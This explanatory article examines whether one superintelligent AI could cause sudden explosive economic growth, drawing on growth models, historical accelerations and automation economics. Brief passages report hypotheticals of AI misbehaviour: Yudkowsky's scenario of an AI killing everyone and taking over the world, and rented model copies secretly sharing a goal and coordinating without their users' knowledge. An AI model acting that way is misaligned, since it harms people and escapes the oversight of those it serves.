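# Could a single superintelligent AI cause a sudden, massive rise in economic growth?

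## What the question asks: size, suddenness and a single cause

Economic growth is the percentage by which an economy's output of goods and services rises in a year, after adjusting for inflation. In the frontier economies, the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes, output per person has grown about 2% a year since 1900. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), an analysis for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson found no sign that this growth was speeding up. World output grows faster, at about 3% a year, because the population also grows and because poorer countries catch up with the frontier. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and in October 2026 forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (Khaleej Times, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026).

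Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a sharp break with this record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose forecast appears among the scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, with output perhaps doubling several times in one year. A narrower and stronger claim is that one superintelligent AI (an AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), or the organisation that owns it, could cause such a rise alone and within months or a few years.

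### Growth rates, doubling times and jumps

Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a total that earlier growth has enlarged. At an annual growth rate g, the doubling time T is the number of years output takes to double, so (1 + g)^T = 2 and T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
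| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% (output doubles each year) | 1 year | 1,024 |
| 900% (output rises tenfold each year) | under 4 months | 10 billion |

A ten-billionfold rise in a decade is implausible, so claims of growth rates that high make sense only for a short period.

Davidson sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year for world output, about ten times the present rate. He judged such growth plausible by 2100 but far from certain. The threshold is a convention, since nothing in the economics changes between 29% and 30%. The definition on its own also sets no minimum duration, so a single exceptional year would qualify.

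That last point matters because growth could plausibly spike for only one year. A level jump is a one-time rise in output after which the old growth rate returns. Suppose AI doubles world output in a single year and growth then falls back to 3%. Ten years from the start, output is 2 × 1.03⁹, or 2.6 times where it began. Ten years of steady 30% growth would have multiplied it by 13.8. But after two years, output is 2.06 times its starting level with the jump and 1.69 times with steady growth, which pulls ahead only during the third year. Someone who had only the early figures would probably think the jump was the bigger event.

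The more cautious forecasts amount to much smaller jumps in the level of output. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* builds one scenario on an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that widespread adoption of AI could leave world output 7% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been. In that scenario the extra growth is 0.68% a year, and from 2036 the growth rate returns to its historical 2.07%, but the gain in output is permanent.

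Exponential growth can be slow. Growth is exponential when the growth rate stays constant, so an economy that grows at 0.25% a year grows exponentially, even though it needs about 280 years to double.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the level reached, fast enough that the equation goes to infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the usual equation, dA/dt = kA^r, for the capability A of an AI system, and the same equation can describe output. Growth is exponential when r = 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1. If r = 2 and an economy starts out growing at 3% a year, each doubling of output also doubles the growth rate. The first doubling then takes about 17 years, the second about 8 and the third about 4, and output goes to infinity after about 33 years.

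Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. Some limit that the equation leaves out would end the growth first, much as overcrowding ends the exponential growth of an animal population. The equation could still be a good guide for a while, and the curve is so steep that even a short period might include an enormous increase.

He also shows that a rising growth rate does not by itself lead to infinite output at a finite date. If each doubling of output adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, instead of doubling it, then successive doublings take roughly a half, a third, a quarter and so on of some fixed time. Those times have no finite sum, so output eventually outgrows every exponential but is still finite at every date. People who say "faster than exponential" often don't say which of these two kinds of growth they mean.

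### An explosion of intelligence and an explosion of output

The thought that a single machine might set off a great acceleration goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a very gifted baby, educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. At that stage he expected an explosive development in science, and by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever moved. (His guess for the date was 1978.)

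Three years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) stated the argument in the form people still quote. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep control of it.

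The argument is about how clever machines become. It doesn't address production or national income, and it leaves open whether each machine could improve on its predecessor by enough to keep the sequence going.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has taken Good's argument further than most, insists on the first of these gaps himself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) writes that an intelligence explosion "is not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speedup". His example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which firms can turn capital into skilled labour at will, by buying computers and running scanned human brains on them as software. World output in that model doubles in a matter of months. Hanson got this result without assuming any mind smarter than an existing human, and he did not ask whether such a mind could invent a smarter one still.

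Conversely, an AI might become vastly more capable over a weekend while steel, power stations and building permits arrive at their usual pace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that much faster technical progress could bring a comparable rise in economic growth if it overcame physical resource constraints. The same paper reports the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. The size of this gap between technical progress and economic growth is disputed, but it seems clear that the gap exists.

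Ord also distinguishes a labour explosion from an intelligence explosion. Many recent models of AI research track the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research labour a fixed stock of computers can yield. If efficiency rose sharply, a laboratory would have far more artificial researchers, but they would be no cleverer than before. Ord calls this a labour explosion and points out that modelling it is not the same as modelling an intelligence explosion. Good's argument concerns the quality of the minds rather than their quantity, and economic growth is different from both because it concerns the output of the whole economy.

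### Three claims that can come apart

The idea that one superintelligent AI would cause a sudden, massive rise in growth combines three claims. The claim about size is that growth could rise past about 30% a year and stay high long enough to multiply output. The claim about suddenness is that the rise could take months or a few years instead of decades. The claim about cause is that a single AI would be responsible for it.

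Suddenness depends on how quickly the growth rate changes, not on how high it gets. People easily confuse the two because growth of 30% a year already sounds sudden. If the growth rate rose by half a percentage point every year, it would take 54 years to go from 3% to 30%, and no single year would stand out as the one when growth took off.

Growth could be massive without being sudden or having a single cause. Yudkowsky describes such a scenario, which he attributes roughly to Hanson and calls an "intelligence combustion". The first AIs are expensive and do a small part of the world's mental work. As they get cheaper, they do more of it, and growth rises gradually and continuously until world output doubles in between a month and a year. No single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes a milder scenario,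 in which growth rises linearly from 2.07% in 2026 to 18% in 2045.

A change could also be sudden and fairly small. If the 7% gain in the Goldman Sachs estimate came in a single year, world growth would rise to about 10% that year and then fall back to 3%. A decade later, output would still be only 7% above its old path.

Growth could also be massive and sudden without a single dominant AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total mental labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. The paper argues that once the AI total rivals the human one, overall research effort will grow fast enough to deliver a century's worth of technical progress in under ten years, followed by explosive industrial expansion. This argument doesn't require the labour to belong to one mind or one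 company, so it would still apply if the AI systems were spread across a thousand rival laboratories.

The oddest combination is a single all-powerful agent with no growth worth mentioning. Yudkowsky has described his own expectation in nearly these terms, in a remark that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes: "My mainline view is that growth stays at 5%/year", after which an AI kills everyone within seconds and converts the world to its own ends. On this view one AI would indeed transform everything suddenly, and no statistical office would ever publish a figure showing it. (A duller case would do as well: a company that owns the only superintelligent AI, uses it sparingly and adds half a percentage point to world growth.)

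So evidence for one of the claims may lend very little support to the others. The growth models that Davidson surveys use totals of labour, capital and technology. If such a model yields 30% growth once machines can replace workers, that result gives some support to the claim about size, but none to the claim that one project would own the machines, because the model leaves out ownership.

### What counts as one agent

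"A single AI" can mean at least four things. It can mean one mind, a system whose parts all follow one plan and share one set of goals. It can mean many copies of one model. A developer trains the model once and can then run a million copies, each of which may have its own instructions and no information about what the others are doing. It can mean one firm, which may own several models and employ thousands of people. Or it can mean one state, which can direct several competing firms by law, by contract or by taking them over.

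The borders between these are soft, as Good saw in 1962. He thought it would be economical for intelligent machines to communicate so as to act together, and that once the links between them were close enough, only "a matter of definition" would settle how many machines there were. He supposed that the first American machine and the first Russian one might meet at a summit and decide to join up, which would make two states' machines one mind. Yudkowsky likewise writes "agency" where others would write "agent", to include well-coordinated groups. He also describes a scenario in which a very large machine intelligence has too little internal bandwidth to hold together, and splits into pieces with goals of their own.

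The economic claim therefore depends much more on coordination and control than on the number of machines. The natural unit of analysis is a single AI project, meaning one organisation, or one AI acting as a unit, that controls its own models, computers and plans. Such a project is a dominant agent if it has more productive power than the rest of the world can match or restrain. Yudkowsky expects something like this to happen, for reasons that depend on how strongly an AI's improvements feed back into further improvement.

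Now suppose that one firm owns the best model in the world and rents it to a million other firms. Each customer uses it to produce an extra $1 million a year and pays $100,000 of that in fees. World output rises by $1 trillion, of which the owner receives $100 billion. The customers keep the other $900 billion, and they decide what to make, whom to hire and where to build. This is diffuse adoption, growth that comes from many firms and people who use AI and each decide for themselves. Counting models or their owners would miss this, because either count would give a single cause.

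The owner may not even be necessary to the growth. If customers could switch within a week to a rival model nearly as good, losing the owner would have little effect. If no rival existed, the owner could stop the growth by cutting off access. That would be an alarming amount of power for one firm, but the firm would be able to halt its customers' plans without having made them.

Small changes to the story give very different answers. The owner might end the rentals and put the copies to work in its own laboratories and factories, so that one firm produced the growth. A government might seize the firm. Or the million copies might share a goal and coordinate without their customers' knowledge, in which case one mind would be running much of the economy even though the rentals looked unchanged.

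## How world growth has sped up before, and what that shows

World economic growth of about 3% a year is recent. For most of human history, output grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Growth became many times faster with the arrival of farming, and again with industry. People who expect AI to speed up growth again often cite these precedents.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist whose model of machine labour was discussed earlier, reads economic history as a sequence of exponential modes. A mode is a long era in which output doubles at a fixed interval, and each mode gives way to a faster one in a comparatively short transition. Hanson explained the idea to general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

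| Mode | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 0.0003% | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 0.08% | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 4.7% | about 60-fold | 10 so far |

The early growth figures come from population estimates. Foragers and farmers lived near subsistence, so extra output mostly meant more people. Hanson calculates the foraging growth rate from a population that rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over 2 million years.

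His projection assumes that another switch would speed up growth by a factor in the same range, 60 to 250. That would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months, approximately. But the IEEE Spectrum article gives the next doubling time as "from a week to a month". The difference is large, because an economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and one that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold.

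The article doesn't include the calculation, but an earlier technical paper suggests where the numbers came from. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits two models to the same history. The simpler model adds up several exponential curves and gives industry a doubling time of 15 years. Hanson prefers the other model, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y by the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. For the switch from farming to industry, the best fit is a = 0.094, which makes the switch very gradual. In this model, the world was still in the middle of that switch in 2000, and industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years, which the economy would reach once the switch ended.

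Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and by 250 gives 38 days and 9 days, close to the printed range of "a week to a month". That range therefore probably combines the starting speed from one model with the 60-fold jump from the other. The two would not match, because the model with the 6.3-year figure has a jump of about 144-fold from farming to industry. Used consistently, the preferred model gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the simpler one gives 0.05 to 4 years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an online critique, quotes a more recent statement by Hanson that has the economy doubling "every few months or faster", which is roughly what the plain division suggests.

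World growth has also been slower than the 6.3-year figure implies. In the preferred model, industry's contribution overtakes the older mode's in 2020. The growth rate at that point is halfway between the two modes' rates, so output doubles about every 12.5 years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Even 15 years now looks a little short. Today's 3% growth doubles output in 23 years, and dividing that by 60 and 250 gives doubling times of nearly five months and about five weeks.

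### More people, more ideas

Hanson's modes describe a pattern but do little to explain it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a mechanism. An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, improves technology faster for everyone. Better technology then supports a larger population.

In the model, output is Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α), where A is the level of technology, p is population, T is the fixed amount of land and α is a number below 1. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the last. Kremer assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that population rises whenever income per person exceeds a certain level and falls whenever it drops below that level. Better technology therefore supports more people at the same income, and population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.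 If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

The other half of the loop is the production of ideas. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology grows at a rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the halves together gives

(dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1−α).

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. This is hyperbolic growth, the case r = 2 in the equation Ord uses for AI capability.

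Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. Annual population growth was roughly half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. He also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another, and found that both technology and population grew faster in those with larger initial populations.

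The loop broke in the twentieth century. Population cannot respond instantly to better technology, because children take years to raise. As technology sped up, births fell behind and income per person began to rise. Higher income had led to more surviving children when incomes were low, but it led to fewer once incomes were high. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including that parents with higher wages give up more income for the time they spend on children, and that richer parents invest more in each child's education. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Kremer's fitted line gives growth of about 2.8% a year for the 1990 population of 5.3 billion, but the actual rate in the 1980s was 1.8%. Roodman put it at 1% in 2020.

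A 1960 forecast shows the risk of extrapolating a growth curve without considering the mechanism behind it. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic equation to about 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. The equation still did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and real population fell behind it only from about 1993.

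After the break, more output no longer led to more inventors as it had before. Kremer also considers the economist Charles Jones's version of the model, in which research has diminishing returns, so each further percentage improvement in technology takes more inventors than the last. In that version, the long-run growth rate of technology depends on how fast the population grows, not on its size. A large but constant population would keep inventing things, but technology's growth rate would gradually fall towards zero.

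### Why fast catch-up growth is a different case

The fastest sustained growth of any large economies was in East Asia. Japan grew about 10% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, as did China for about three decades after 1978. At that rate, output doubles in a little over seven years. South Korea and Taiwan also had decades of very fast growth. Even 10% a year is only about a third of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

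They are also examples of catch-up growth, in which a poorer country adopts machines, methods and forms of organisation that already exist in richer ones. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use technology invented elsewhere. A country at the frontier has nobody to copy and must wait for new ideas, so catch-up growth slows as the gap closes. Roodman notes that Japan's rapid expansion was transitional in this way.

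China's 10% growth and the other East Asian cases show that an economy can build factories, ports and power stations at that pace for decades when the designs already exist. They don't show that frontier countries could reach 10% by trying harder. But if AI produced designs far ahead of current practice, the whole world would be in something like Japan's position in 1955, with a backlog of better methods to put into use. Growth of 10% would then have a precedent, but anyone forecasting a higher rate would have to explain why construction and training could go faster than they did in the best cases so far.

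### How sudden the accelerations were, and who caused them

Every past acceleration was gradual when measured in years. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson dates the speed-up before farming as lasting from around 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago, and the one before full industrial growth as lasting from 1600 to 1900. By Kremer's figures, growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century. That is an average rise of 0.015 percentage points per year, far too small for anyone to detect from one year to the next.

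Hanson instead measures suddenness by comparing the length of each switch with the doubling time of the era before it. The industrial switch took 300 years, a third of the 900 years a farming economy took to double. The farming switch, on the dates just given, took 95,000 years, nearly two-fifths of the time a foraging economy took to double. The same fractions of today's doubling time would be five or six years. The IEEE Spectrum article similarly estimates that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, output would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from the trend, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

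Past speed-ups therefore point to a sudden transition only if transitions get shorter as the economy grows faster. There is some reason to think they would, because farming could spread no faster than farming families multiplied or their neighbours changed their way of life, while computers can spread without waiting for a new generation of people. But this reason comes from the nature of computers, and the historical ratios add little support. Laws, buildings and people's habits might well change as slowly as before.

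No single actor stands out as the cause of these changes. In *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition*, Rowthorn and Seabright (2010) try to explain the "multiple adoption" of agriculture about 10,000 years ago, in which many groups took up farming even though the first farmers had worse health and nutrition than foragers. Britain led industrialization, but thousands of inventors and firms took part, and the methods spread abroad. Hanson thinks most innovation consists of small gains by the people who build and use things. China after 1978 may be the closest case to an acceleration set off by one decision-maker, but even there the government changed the rules while hundreds of millions of people did the work.

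This record is only weak evidence against the idea that one AI would cause the next acceleration, because an AI might copy itself a million times, which no farmer or mill owner could do. A small group can also change the world's growth rate, in a way that came up in the online discussion of Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. A part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest has little effect on total growth until it makes up a large share, and then its effect is big. One commenter imagined an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. By the time it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to overall growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. Early farmers were a small, fast-growing group of this kind, though they were spread over many communities with no common plan.

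### What two transitions can support

Hanson's projection of the next growth mode rests on two economic transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. He sometimes adds an earlier one, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human numbers, but that one isn't between two economies. Two cases are hardly enough to establish a range for the next. Small changes of method have also changed the projection a good deal. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email to a discussion list, Hanson (1998) gave a next doubling time of between one month and four years. In the December 2000 version of his paper, Hanson (2000) gave one in days and said that the evidence "weakly suggests" it. He has since noted that the IEEE Spectrum article opens with "I expect", which is bolder than the "may" in his own last draft.

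The early data are poor. Hanson's output series comes from the economic historian DeLong (1998), who had income estimates only from 1820 onwards and estimated earlier incomes from population growth. Most of the population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Kremer also used. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the atlas's pre-1500 figures for most countries "little more than guesses". Hanson and Kremer don't independently confirm each other, because they fitted different curves to largely the same rough data.

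Kremer can partly defend his result, because random errors in the atlas would hide the relationship he found. If the atlas puts population too low at one date, growth to the next date looks too high, so small populations seem to grow fast. But the errors in a historian's guesses may not be random.

Even where the data are better, economists disagree about the shape of the growth curve. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts instead of equal percentages, and that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, also found strong evidence for additive growth. If they are right, the percentage growth rate of productivity gradually falls between the breaks,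 and the breaks don't match Hanson's modes. Roodman instead fitted one continuously accelerating process to the whole record. But in a comment on Garfinkel's essay that is evidently his, he concedes that acceleration may have come in episodes, because output in 1820 was surprisingly high compared with what his model predicted from data up to 1700.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the more basic objection that a trend in growth modes comes with no rule for when to apply it, a problem better data would not fix. It gives the example of someone asking whether a single 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity. The bomb would damage the world economy within minutes, far faster than any past transition, but we know the history of transitions is irrelevant because we understand what bombs do. If we must understand the mechanism before we can tell whether the trend applies, the trend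 seems to add nothing. A commenter who appears to be Hanson replies that his critics offer "no other basis for estimating such rates".

The objection seems right about Hanson's numbers. A doubling time of a few weeks isn't a good estimate just because we have no better one, and the 1960 population forecast failed because it kept following the same curve after a mechanism had changed. The objection doesn't refute his whole case, since he also has an economic argument about machines that replace workers. It applies equally to anyone who expects growth of 2 or 3% to continue because it has continued so far.

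A forecaster in 1700 who expected past growth to continue would have been badly wrong about the next two centuries. Growth had been around 0.1% a year or less for several thousand years, a far longer record than anyone now has for growth of 2 or 3%. Roodman adds that economic theory gives little reason to treat steady growth as a law. Standard models produce it only when economists assume that some input grows at a fixed rate. Population is the most natural candidate, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year.

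Roodman's model shows that a good fit to past growth guarantees little about the future. In the model, the chance that world output never goes to infinity is about 1 in 10^69, and the median date for the explosion is 2047. Roodman doesn't take this literally, and thinks it suggests only that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look. Growth could also slow down. Population growth falls to 0.7% a year by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection. In the version of Kremer's model with diminishing returns to research, slower population growth eventually slows technical progress, unless something other than people can do the inventing.

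## Growth from machines that can do human work and build more machines

Labour limits growth today because a country can buy twice as many trucks within a few years, but can double its workforce only by waiting for children to grow up or admitting a great many immigrants. Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. In Kremer's model, labour was accumulable until higher incomes stopped leading to more children, which Davidson dates to about 1880 in the richer countries.

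### Why more machines don't keep growth going

Capital, meaning equipment, buildings and computers, is still accumulable. A production function, which is an equation giving the output that any mix of inputs yields, shows why that isn't enough. A common one is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labour, A is technology and α is about one-third. If capital doubles while labour and technology stay the same, output rises by only 26%. Savings also rise by 26%, but there are now twice as many machines to replace as they wear out. A country that keeps adding capital and nothing else eventually spends all its savings on replacements, and growth stops. Davidson gives the example of a world that makes more and more laptops. The first ones help people work better, but eventually there is nobody left to use another.

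Suppose a company announces robots that can do anything a human worker can do, for less money. Davidson calls this case extreme, but it shows the mechanism. Firms could buy robots to do their work, so the supply of labour could again grow with output. More output would pay for more robots, which would produce more output and more ideas. Growth accelerated in the past when more output supported more people, who produced more output and ideas, and Davidson expects by default that it would accelerate again with robots.

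### An economy that runs on capital alone

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of research on AI and growth, describes the simplest version of this economy. If machines can replace people at every task, human work makes up a smaller and smaller share of the total as machines multiply. In the limit, the production function is Y = aK, where Y is yearly output, K is capital, and a is the output-capital ratio, or how many dollars of output a dollar of capital yields in a year.

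Each year the economy saves a fraction s of its output and turns it into new capital, while a fraction d of the old capital wears out. Capital therefore grows by saK − dK, and since output is proportional to capital, both grow at the rate

g = s·a − d.

In this equation, each new machine is as useful as the last, so growth does not slow. The table assumes a savings rate of 25% and depreciation of 5% a year.

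| Output-capital ratio | New capital each year | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8.3% | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 3.8 years |
| 1.4 | 35% | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 1.9 years |

The first row is close to the present. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a figure of $70 trillion for the US capital stock, and Trammell and Korinek put US output in 2024 at $29 trillion, which gives a ratio of output to capital of about 0.4. Full automation therefore raises growth dramatically only if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce. If a dollar spent on them brought in only 30 or 40 cents a year, an economy could automate every job and still grow at just 3% or 5% a year.

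Better technology would raise the ratio over time, which would raise the growth rate. If the ratio starts at 1 and improves by 3% a year, growth rises from 20% to nearly 29% in ten years. Trammell and Korinek show that even if people save less as they get richer, the savings rate can't fall fast enough to cancel this acceleration, under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption.

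### What a machine worker would have to cost

One of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments that AI could bring explosive growth depends on the cost of a machine worker. They divide capital into ordinary equipment and machine workers, hold technology constant, and use American figures for the workforce (165 million) and the capital stock. On these assumptions, growth exceeds 30% a year if a machine worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is again the savings rate. At a savings rate of 25%, the limit is about $20,700.

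They put the actual cost at about $15,000, the price in 2023 of enough AI hardware to match one human brain. On one estimate they use, the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year, while a dollar's worth of that hardware could do about 2 × 10^18 a year. At that price, an economy that saves 20% of its output would just reach the threshold.

The estimate for the brain could easily be ten times too low. In that case a machine worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, and at that pace a tenfold difference in cost would disappear in a little over eight years.

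A more lasting difficulty is that the $15,000 doesn't include a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot. If that is added, their formula gives growth of only about 9% a year at a savings rate of 25%, before depreciation. But a robot that worked three shifts a day at twice the normal pace would do the work of six people, which would cut the cost per worker to about $19,000 and bring growth back above 30%. The result can therefore be fast catch-up growth or explosive growth, depending on plausible assumptions about how much work one robot does.

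The argument from increasing returns adds research to the loop, since extra output can fund new ideas as well as machines. Diminishing returns to research slow this loop but don't necessarily stop it. The estimate used in the argument implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Doubling all the machines then needs to raise output by only about 60% for the combined effect to be a doubling (1.6 × 1.25 = 2), and any larger increase makes growth hyperbolic. Copying a factory exactly, robots included, should raise output by 100%, well above the 60% needed.

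Their remaining argument is that automation could cause a large one-time jump in output. If people still have to do 10% of tasks and machines do the rest almost for free, all the workers can move to the remaining tasks. Under moderate assumptions about how well one task can substitute for another, output then rises a hundredfold. If people still have to do 25% of tasks and substitution is weaker, it rises eightfold. With explosive growth defined as 30% a year, the hundredfold rise would qualify if it happened within 17 years, and the eightfold rise if it happened within eight.

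Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument the weakest of the three, partly because supplying labor "almost for free" would require a great many machines. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, which is fewer than the number of human workers in the United States.

### Hanson's model and the price of computers

Hanson (1998) derived explosive growth from a fairly ordinary model. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, he told an email discussion list that machines able to replace workers could easily raise growth tenfold or more. He later set out the full model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

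He meant the estimate to be conservative, so he assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy, and that doubling every input less than doubles output. In his model, ordinary computers help human workers and intelligent ones replace them. Both kinds cost the same, and their price halves every two years. At first, intelligent computers are too expensive to use in place of people. Once the price falls far enough, firms buy as many as they can profitably employ.

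After that point, the growth rate is

g = (t + m·p) / (1 − k − m),

where t is the growth rate of general technology, p is the rate at which computers get cheaper, k is the weight of ordinary capital in production and m is the combined weight of computers and labour. Hanson sets t at 1%, k at 0.5 and m at 0.27, and halving every two years makes p about 35%. Growth comes out at 45%, compared with 4.3% before machine intelligence. (The 45% is a continuous rate, which compounds to 57% over a year.) Output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

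Nearly all of this growth comes from the falling price of computers. If computers stopped getting cheaper, p would be zero and the formula would give 4.3%, the same as before machine workers existed. If their price halved every four years, growth would be about 28% a year. The model also prices a machine worker as if it were only a computer. The prices of robot motors and joints have never fallen nearly as fast as computer prices, so the 45% figure probably suits office work better than construction.

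The result changes less if a few jobs remain human. If customers' insistence on human service keeps labour's weight in production at 0.05 instead of zero, the doubling time lengthens from 18 months to 27, which is still growth of about 36% a year.

Hanson also considers how sudden the change would be. In a version of his model with many kinds of job, humans have a bigger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others. If that advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. This requires output per person to grow by 22% a year over those years, so part of the boom is assumed from the start.

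The paper cites a separate projection by Hanson, based on historical growth, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one or two years. This has not happened, which counts against the projection but not against the model, since the model gives no date.

### Automating production and automating research

Hanson's formula gives such a low figure without cheaper computers because he assumed diminishing returns. The weights k and m add up to 0.77, as if the other 23% of output depended on something nobody can make more of. Trammell and Korinek treat land and other natural resources as such an input, but they put its share of income below 5%. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth under full automation is 1% ÷ 0.23, or 4.3%, with Hanson's 23% share and 1% ÷ 0.05, or 20%, with a 5% share. Differences in this share could explain much of the disagreement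 about how much growth would rise.

Even so, Trammell and Korinek find that automating the production of goods and services, including the machines that produce them, would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions. This holds even if humans still do all the research, because machines that can build more machines can multiply without new ideas.

Automating research while people still make the goods has a less certain effect. Evidence from the whole US economy suggests that research effort has to grow about three times as fast as the technology it produces. If machines do the research, effort grows with the money available to buy them. But if production still needs people and their number is constant, output grows only as fast as technology does. The budget for machine researchers then grows only about a third as fast as required, and progress gradually slows.

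A growing population would sustain technological growth, but automating research would raise its long-run rate only modestly. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the rate would rise from one-third of the population growth rate to one-half. If population grows 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

That is the outcome in the very long run, but much more could happen before then. If software matched the brain's efficiency, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. Estimates also suggest that research gets harder much more slowly for chips and software than for the economy as a whole, and some researchers think this could let AI speed up its own improvement. Automated researchers might also invent the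 robots that automate production, which Trammell and Korinek think could make a temporary acceleration permanent.

### Nine objections and how much they weigh

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine arguments against explosive growth and judge how likely each is to prevent it, assuming AI can do most or all human work.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
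| Governments will restrict AI | The restrictions would have to be global and last for decades | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | Use of land and energy could grow at least a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation will be slow | The last tasks to go give the biggest gains | Unlikely |
| AI will be too unreliable to deploy | This would have to leave a large share of tasks to people | Unlikely |
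| Research will be harder than expected | Machine workers could multiply without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Official estimates show little systematic error | Unlikely |
| People will prefer human-made goods | Output could still rise many times over | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them made labour accumulable | Very unlikely |
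| The laws of physics set limits | The economy is still far below them | Very unlikely |

These verdicts are judgements, and the chances that individual objections hold add up. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds of explosive growth this century if AI reaches this level, and say that anything under 20% would be unreasonably low. They also point out that the objections are linked. If many intelligent machines turn out to be less useful than in the models, governments will find it easier to restrict them and firms will feel less urgency to automate.

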